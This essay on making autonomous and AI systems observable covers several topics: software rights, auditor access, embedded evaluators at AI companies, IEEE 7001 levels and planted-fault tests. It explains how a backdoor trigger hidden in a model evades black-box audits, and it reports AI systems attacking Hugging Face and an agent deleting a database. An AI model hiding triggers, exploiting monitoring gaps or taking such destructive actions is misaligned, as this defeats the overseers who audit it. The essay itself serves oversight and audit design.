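Under US defence contracts, the government's rights in software depend mainly on who paid to develop it. If the government paid for all the development, it gets unlimited rights. If the government and the company shared the cost, the government can normally use the software only for government purposes for the first five years, and without restriction after that. If the company paid for everything, the government gets "restricted" rights, which limit copying and sharing. For commercial software, the government usually accepts the same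 licence as other customers.

These rules can leave testers unable to inspect the part of a system that makes its decisions. If a company develops a drone's planner with its own money and an air force then pays it to add a better camera, the air force gets broad rights in the camera software but few in the planner. Its testers can see the list of objects that goes into the planner and the route that comes out, but not the planner's written rules, even though an engineer could read them in an afternoon. Rights to use software also don't guarantee that testers receive it, so the contract must separately require the company to deliver the source code.

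Porter and colleagues want the government to own the rights to decision software, partly so that it can reuse modules in other systems. Testing alone doesn't seem to require ownership. A licence to read the planner, record its internal values and run it on altered inputs would be enough, and a company might sell that for much less. The government should ask for the licence before it chooses a supplier, while companies are still competing, because afterwards the company holding the code has little reason to offer a good price.

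### Reasons for secrecy and the answers to them

Developers have good reasons to limit access. A planner's scoring rules may have taken years to tune, and a competitor who saw them could copy them in a week. An enemy who learned that a detector discards anything below 50% confidence would know how good its camouflage has to be. Records also contain personal information. A car's video shows pedestrians and number plates, and an agent's transcript may include a customer's medical or financial details. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives similar reasons for not publishing everything relevant to its safety work. Some of it could help malicious actors, and some, such as information about computing and training, is commercially sensitive.

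These arguments are all stronger against publishing the records than against showing them to a tester. In a secure room, the tester works on the developer's premises and machines, and takes away conclusions but no files. This removes most of the risk of theft, but the tester still learns things that could be useful to a rival. Such agreements therefore often include confidentiality terms and waiting periods before a tester can join a competitor. A drawback is that the tester may have to depend on the developer's own tools to search the records.

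Redaction works better for personal details than for technical ones. An engineer can replace a customer's name in a transcript without affecting the diagnosis. Blurring faces in video from a car is riskier, because a detector may react differently to the blurred images when the video is replayed. It is safer to keep the original sealed for investigators and give everyone else the blurred copy.

Access can also come in stages. The AI Act lets market surveillance authorities see a high-risk system's documentation and datasets, but they can demand source code only if other tests and checks have proved insufficient and they need the code to assess compliance. This order is sensible for most audits, but it works less well if the auditor can't tell from the outside that anything is missing.

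When someone claims a trade secret, a neutral party can examine the disputed information. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of a customer in Austria who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. It held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles used. A company that considers the details secret must give them to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the customer's right to an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy. The judges added that just handing over a complex formula would not be an adequate explanation.

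### What auditors miss from outside

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors who can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs miss several kinds of problem. It compares this black-box access with white-box access, which lets auditors read and change the model's internal numbers, and with "outside-the-box" access to training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

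For example, suppose a model behaves well unless its input contains a hidden trigger, one particular sequence of three word fragments from a vocabulary of 50,000. There are 50,000³, or 125 trillion, such sequences, so an auditor making a million queries a day would need about 340,000 years to try them all. With access to the model's internals, the auditor can calculate which fragments push the output toward the bad behaviour and search in that direction. This search has some chance of success, but it may still fail, particularly if someone hid the trigger skilfully.

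Casper and colleagues give other examples. Auditors with only a query interface can't study a system's components separately, so a filter that blocks bad answers may hide that the model produces many of them. They also can't retrain the model slightly to see whether a supposedly removed ability comes back. Explanations they build from inputs and outputs alone can be misleading.

When outside testers get access matters as well as how much access they get. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that outsiders usually tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Such testing could not have caught the incident in which OpenAI's systems attacked the AI company Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every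 place where staff use the model, and testers cannot assess these from the finished model alone.

The case for deeper access is strong, but it rests on what auditors could find, and interpreting a network's internals is still unreliable. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports a comment by Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests also matter.

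### Evaluators inside the AI companies

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both began letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Outsiders had previously seen much less. In June, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol remotely, under a confidentiality agreement. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based solely on a report that Anthropic had written, so the reviewers were checking the company's account, not the evidence behind it. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed no conclusions.

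On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like" access. The team has six members, and Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out their terms, which are considerably narrower than METR's at Anthropic:

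| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six people | Six people for four months | A team for six weeks from early December |
| Access | "Employee-like", with company equipment and internal tools | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models with raw reasoning, selected tests and many past transcripts |
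| What the company can remove | Non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| What evaluators can disclose about the limits | Whether Anthropic removed anything, and whether findings depended on it | How removals and unconfirmed statements affect the conclusions | Which requests OpenAI declined, and the effect on the conclusions |

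OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its own access is not comparable to that. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, criticises the narrow scope, the lists of pre-approved staff and the lack of access to Slack, where employees talk to each other. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

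Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but agrees that it falls short of Altman's promise. The shortfall varies by evaluator. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date and set its own priorities within that run. It will sample versions of the model saved during training, transcripts of the model's attempts and the monitors' records. This could be more useful than a desk and a Slack account for finding out how a model came to make bad choices. Goodfire will analyse models' internal numbers, but mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its role looks a lot like contract work.

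Written records matter even to evaluators who work on site. Under its rule on conversations, Apollo Research can't publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes the fact independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for two weeks. If the monitoring log has a two-week gap, Apollo can report the finding. If there is no log, Apollo can ask OpenAI to confirm the statement. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined and how this limits the conclusions.

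The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is harder to defend. Transluce will be able to test at least one such model, and Apollo argues that some of the most severe risks arise during internal use, long before release. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This is better than no one seeing them, but the committee's members belong to the organisation being assessed.

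Even when an evaluator has generous access, readers may not see much of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That may well be true, and METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know where the gaps are.

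They still can't check the reasoning across those gaps, and METR reports that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. A second evaluator with the same access could examine that evidence independently and publish whether it agreed. The public would then depend less on one group's judgment, and competitors would learn no more of Anthropic's secrets.

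## How can observability be written as a requirement and checked?

A requirement for observability can be tested if it states who must be able to find out what from the system's records, how reliably and how fast. The most direct check is to plant known faults in the system and see whether people who haven't been told about them can find them. IEEE 7001-2021, a standard on transparency, helps buyers decide what to ask for. But meeting one of its levels shows that a feature such as a log is present, not that anyone can diagnose a fault with it.

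### Rewriting "the system shall be transparent"

If a contract for the night-time car requires only that "the system shall be transparent", the manufacturer could offer a dashboard display, a long manual or a terabyte of sensor data, and the buyer would have no grounds for rejecting any of them. Middleton (2021) says in *Best Practice for Effective Requirements and Measures for Autonomous Defense Systems* that a good requirement gives a definite basis for acceptance or rejection, has only one reading and states the conditions in which it applies.

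A number alone doesn't make a requirement testable. Middleton gives the example of a robotic vehicle that must keep its "assigned formation position" for 95% of manoeuvres, which leaves the position undefined. His improved version puts the vehicle 400 to 800 metres to the side of the nearest friendly vehicle and 600 to 1,200 metres from it lengthwise. It must start moving within 10 seconds of that vehicle doing so. If it is out of position, it must send a message giving the reason, which is a small observability requirement.

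Middleton also rejects the percentage of time in position as a measure, because it doesn't show why the vehicle strayed. He would record the vehicle's actual position, the position it calculated and its safety warnings. If the calculated position is wrong, the fault is in perception. If it is right and the vehicle was avoiding a real obstacle, there may be no fault.

A sensible first step for transparency is to list the questions that people will need to answer. *Transparency as Answerability* (2026) does this for each role around a system. In its case study, many of the gaps came from unrecorded informal decisions and an undisclosed human fallback. A driverless taxi could have the same problem. If a remote operator guides it around a parked lorry and the log omits this, testers will wrongly attribute the manoeuvre to its planner.

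For the night-time car, the contract could replace the one vague sentence with these requirements (an illustration, with invented numbers):

| Subject | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Content | Whenever an object is within 60 metres, the car records the object list, predicted paths, chosen option, best rejected option and reason for the choice |
| Completeness | At least 999 in 1,000 planning cycles have a full, linked record, and the log marks every gap |
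| Timing | Time stamps from all the car's computers agree to within 10 milliseconds after eight hours of driving |
| Access | The buyer's testers can read the records within an hour of a run, without the manufacturer's help |
| Diagnosis | Analysts who didn't build the car identify the faulty stage for at least 90% of planted faults, within two hours each |

The diagnosis requirement is the most important, because a manufacturer could meet the other four and still produce records that nobody can interpret. It also leaves the manufacturer free to choose the method. Middleton says the US Department of Defense generally prefers requirements that do this. But testers can check it only once the car works, whereas they can check the content and timing on an early prototype.

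### What IEEE 7001 measures

IEEE published standard 7001-2021 in March 2022. IEEE SA's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* lists the five groups the standard serves: users, the wider public, people who certify systems, accident investigators and expert advisers in legal proceedings. The standard has a separate scale for each group.

Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, describe the draft that became the standard. It defines transparency as a transfer of honest information about the causes of an action, in a form that is meaningful to the recipient. The scales run from 0 to 5, and an assessor decides whether the feature required for a level is demonstrably present. For accident investigators, the draft's levels for robots are, in shortened form:

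| Level | What investigators get |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | A recording of the robot's surroundings before and during an accident, which they can play back |
| 2 | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and actuator outputs |
| 3 | As level 2, but the log follows an existing open or industry standard and includes high-level decisions |
| 4 | As level 3, plus the reasons for those decisions |
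| 5 | As level 4, plus tools from the designers for visualising the log |

These levels are cumulative, so a car that logs its reasons in detail but in the manufacturer's own format would fail level 3 and score no higher than a car that records only its sensors and motors. Uber's log, which showed the predicted paths and the decision to delay braking, could have had this problem. A common format is valuable, but a buyer who mainly wants to know why the car acted should ask for a log of its reasons as a separate requirement.

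A recorder can follow a standard format without recording the reasons for a system's decisions. The draft recorder standard in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) has a field for each decision and its reason, but the field is optional.

The draft of IEEE 7001 describes two procedures. A System Transparency Assessment scores an existing system for each group and cites the evidence. A System Transparency Specification sets the levels a new system must reach and explains why. Winfield and colleagues work through one example of each, a teddy bear with a built-in chatbot and a robot vacuum cleaner for hospitals:

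| Group | Teddy bear, assessed | Hospital cleaner, specified |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 and 2: manual and interactive guide | 1 and 2: the same |
| Public | 1: announces that it is a robot | 1 and 2: lights and sounds, visible sensors, public information on stored data |
| Certifiers | 2: safety certificate and description of how it was validated | 3: these plus a simulation |
| Accident investigators | 2: basic log | 3: log of high-level decisions |
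| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 2: ethical risk assessment | 4: risk assessment plus complete audit trails |

Both products are fictional, and published assessments of real systems are hard to find, so nobody can yet tell how often two assessors would give the same product the same score. That is a serious gap for a standard meant to make transparency measurable. The cleaner's specification is still a useful model because it includes reasons for not requiring more. According to the specification, investigators don't need level 4 or 5 because the cleaner has few behaviours and doesn't learn.

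A contract should never require only "compliance with IEEE 7001". Under the draft, a system complies if it reaches level 1 for a single group, so a robot would qualify with only a suitable user manual. Winfield and colleagues themselves call a bare statement of compliance misleading.

*Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026) also criticizes the standard for not specifying how to structure the data for each event. Two cars could both log "reasons" at level 4, one as a rule with its values and the other as the word "safe". Winfield and colleagues chose generic wording so that the standard would fit everything from drones to loan software, and hoped that more precise versions for particular industries would follow. Until those versions exist, the buyer has to specify the details.

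### Can the log tell two faults apart?

Diagnosability gives an exact way to decide whether a log contains enough detail. Lafortune, Lin and Hadjicostis (2018), in *On the history of diagnosability and opacity in discrete event systems*, trace the theory to practical problems in the early 1990s. Ford wanted cars to diagnose faults in systems such as exhaust gas recirculation while being driven. Johnson Controls made heating and ventilation equipment whose faulty parts were often hard to reach. The cars and the equipment had few sensors, so software had to infer faults from a model. Meera Sampath and colleagues at the University of Michigan published the definition of diagnosability in 1995.

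The theory treats a run as a sequence of events, only some of which the recorder logs. The fault itself, f, is an unlogged event. Let s be any run that ends in f, let t be anything that can happen next, and let P(st) be the part of the whole sequence that appears in the log. The fault is diagnosable if there is a number n such that, whenever t contains at least n events:

- every possible run with the same log, P(st), also contains f.

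In other words, within n events of the fault, the log could not have come from a run without that fault. A fault is therefore not diagnosable if runs with and without it can produce the same log indefinitely.

Suppose a dummy cyclist repeatedly crosses a test track in front of the car. The log notes each crossing, and adds "no braking" if no brake command follows within a second. In this illustration, the car can fail because its detector misses the cyclist or because its software suppresses the brake command:

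| What happens | Log of outputs only | Log with "object confirmed" added |
|---|---|---|
| The car works properly | Crossing, braking | Crossing, object confirmed, braking |
| The detector misses the cyclist | Crossing, no braking | Crossing, no braking |
| The software suppresses braking | Crossing, no braking | Crossing, object confirmed, no braking |

If the log records only outputs, testers can tell that something went wrong but not what. More crossings don't help, because either fault adds the same two entries each time. If the log also includes "object confirmed", testers can identify the fault from the next entry after it occurs, so n = 1.

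The added event doesn't distinguish every pair of faults. A wrong prediction and suppressed braking still look the same, as they do with a crash recorder that leaves out planning. To tell them apart, the car also has to record whether it predicted a collision.

In larger systems, software can search for such pairs. Lafortune and colleagues describe a method from the early 2000s that combines two copies of the system's model and searches for matching logs where only one copy has the fault. Its running time grows as a polynomial in the size of the model, so engineers can often run the check before they build the recorder.

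Some faults become certain only after a delay. Software documentation from FAU, a German university, includes a small machine in which an event must occur twice in a row to prove that a fault has happened. Such a delay is acceptable in a test report, but a car that must respond to its own fault also needs a limit, in seconds, on the delay.

The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the model and covers only the faults that engineers have listed. The Michigan researchers had "sharp" faults in mind, such as a valve stuck open. A detector that gradually gets worse at night has no single moment of failure, and no one can list every way a neural network might go wrong.

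The guarantee also depends on the recorder. If it loses the entry "object confirmed", suppressed braking will look like a missed detection. In *Robust codiagnosability of discrete event systems*, Basilio and Lafortune extend the theory to cases where the diagnosing software can fail. A simpler precaution in the car is to have the detector write "no object" when it finds nothing. If neither entry appears, testers know a record is missing.

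### A blind test with planted faults

A diagnosable log contains enough information to identify the fault, but an analyst still has to find that information among millions of entries. Checking whether people can do this requires having them try.

Robotics researchers have come close to such a test by staging accidents. In *What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*, Winkle, Jirotka and colleagues (2020) proposed hiring an actor to play an elderly woman found collapsed near her care robot. Outside investigators would receive the robot's recorder data and witness statements, and report what they thought had happened and why.

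*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes an accident with a powered exoskeleton that the same research project staged in February 2024. A volunteer playing a warehouse worker scuffled with a colleague, and later a box fell on him. The organisers had planned for a power cut to cause this second accident. The two investigators knew only what type of robot was involved.

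The investigators identified the power cut with high confidence because every value in the log dropped to zero. They could not settle whether the worker had pushed his colleague. The log showed no arm movement at the time, but a fault that day had stopped the recorder from capturing the muscle sensors' data, and this one missing stream left the question open. One staged accident can't give a success rate, and no investigators worked without the log for comparison.

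An acceptance test for the car could provide both. It might work like this (the design and results are an illustration):

1. One team plants 60 faults: 20 missed detections, 20 wrong predictions and 20 suppressed brake commands. It adds 20 healthy runs in which the cyclist stops at the kerb and the car rightly doesn't brake.
2. Analysts who didn't build the car receive the records in random order. They don't know how many runs contain each fault.
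3. They have two hours per run to name the faulty stage or answer "no fault". Late answers count as wrong, so that the hardest cases don't drop out of the average time.
4. A second group does the same with only video and the brake log.

The first group's answers might look like this:

| Planted fault | Answered "detection" | Answered "prediction" | Answered "suppressed" | Answered "no fault" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
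| Missed detection | 19 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong prediction | 0 | 11 | 8 | 1 |
| Suppressed braking | 0 | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| None | 0 | 1 | 0 | 19 |

The analysts were right in 59 of 80 cases, or 74%. They were nearly perfect on missed detections and healthy runs, but little better than chance at telling wrong predictions from suppressed braking. The log probably lacks the predicted path, or displays it in a way that people can't follow. The manufacturer should fix the log and repeat the test with new runs.

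To show with 95% confidence that analysts identify at least 90% of faults, a test needs 29 faults if the analysts make no mistakes, 46 if they make one and 61 if they make two. A perfect score on 20 faults of one kind shows only that the true rate for that kind is above about 86%. These figures assume independent cases, so 20 near-copies of one fault provide much less evidence than 20 different ones.

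The planted faults must also be realistic. The easiest way to create a missed detection is to delete the cyclist from the object list, but the cyclist then vanishes in a single frame, and analysts may learn to recognise the deletion. It would be better to use a detector trained without night-time images, or a dummy in dark clothes. The team should also plant a few faults of a kind the analysts haven't been told about, to see whether they report something unfamiliar or force it into a familiar category.

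Records from real incidents may be less complete than those from a test. *Decision Evidence Maturity Model for Agentic AI* (2026) scores how fully an outsider can reconstruct a software agent's decision. Artificial traces of the relevant type averaged 71.1%, while three public incidents, including one in which an agent deleted a database, each scored 57.1%. Three incidents are too few for a general estimate, and the companies may have had data they didn't publish. Still, a buyer would be wise to repeat the blind test with records from vehicles in service.

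### Checking the records themselves

Analysts can pass the blind test with records that are wrong in ways the planted faults didn't expose. Separate checks can cover the main possibilities (the pass marks are again illustrative):

| Check | Method | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Missing records | Count planning cycles independently and compare with the log. Cut the power and overload the storage on purpose | At most 1 in 1,000 missing, and every gap marked |
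| Clock error | Flash a light in front of the camera and send the brake controller a signal at the same instant | Time stamps within 10 milliseconds, at the start and after eight hours |
| Replay | Rerun 1,000 recorded choices with the same software and inputs | At least 995 identical choices |
| Faithfulness | Change the factor that the stated reason names and rerun the choice | The choice changes as the reason implies in at least 45 of 50 cases |

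The social robot standard helps with the first two. It requires a checksum for every record, a count of the records stored, and the times of the oldest and newest records. Each entry can include both the robot's time and the recorder's, in case their clocks differ. But a total count doesn't show where records are missing, so the planner should also number its cycles.

Testers need to repeat the clock check after a long drive because small errors accumulate. A clock that runs fast by 20 parts in a million gains about 0.6 seconds in eight hours. A car moving at 15 metres a second travels about 9 metres in those 0.6 seconds.

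If the stated reason for continuing is that the predicted chance of a collision was below the braking threshold, testers can check its faithfulness by replaying the choice with the threshold set below that chance. If the car still continues, something else may have kept it going. The stated reason could still be true, because two causes may each have been enough to stop the car from braking. Testers should try changing likely causes together before they call a reason false. They should also change things the reason doesn't mention, such as the colour of the cyclist's coat, to see whether an unstated factor affects the choice.

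This check also matters for IEEE 7001, because its definition of transparency requires honest information. An assessor who only confirms that the log has a column of reasons won't discover if the reasons are false. The draft's working group debated whether systems should offer explanations, since an explanation is the system's own interpretation and can introduce errors that a plain log would not.

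### How much observability to demand

The amount of observability required should depend on what could go wrong. Winfield and colleagues recommend using an ethical risk assessment to choose IEEE 7001 levels, and expect safety-critical systems to need higher levels. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) similarly starts from the damage that could follow if experts cannot check a system's outputs. It gives the example of pedestrian detection in a vehicle, where investigators may have to trace individual decisions closely after an accident.

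Chance and colleagues point out that assurance becomes harder as a system takes on more ambitious tasks, so the tasks matter as well as the severity of failures. The hospital cleaner works near frail people, but its few fixed behaviours are a good reason to accept a simpler log. A buyer can also ask for less observability where failures are common enough to judge the system by its error rate, as with the invoice-sorting agent.

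As an illustration, a buyer might scale the demands like this:

| System | Serious failure | Reasonable demand |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuum cleaner at home | Damaged furniture | Basic event log |
| Agent that refunds airline tickets | Many wrong refunds, mostly recoverable | All tool calls, results and reasoning, with a small blind test |
| Driverless taxi | Death | Reasons for each choice, tools to read them, and a full blind test repeated after major software changes |

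Risk can also determine the time limit for diagnosis. Suppose a fleet drives 2 million kilometres a day and a fault causes a serious crash every 10 million kilometres, or about once every five days. The fleet can expect six more crashes if engineers take 30 days to find the fault, compared with 0.4 if they take two days. The company could, and probably should, ground the fleet instead, but then it loses a day of service for each day of diagnosis. Either way, the buyer has a reason to pay for faster diagnosis.

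In their work on ethics assurance, Porter and colleagues warn that inappropriate transparency can make a system less acceptable. They leave transparency out of their core ethical principles and treat it as support for the rest of the argument.

A transparency score also doesn't measure how well a system decides. A car could reach level 5 for accident investigators and record, accurately and in a standard format, that it detected a cyclist, predicted a collision and continued because its goals put punctuality first. Investigators would find the cause in minutes, but the car would still be unfit for the road. A car that drives very well but keeps no log would score zero. The contract therefore needs separate pass marks for driving and observability, and a system should have to meet both.
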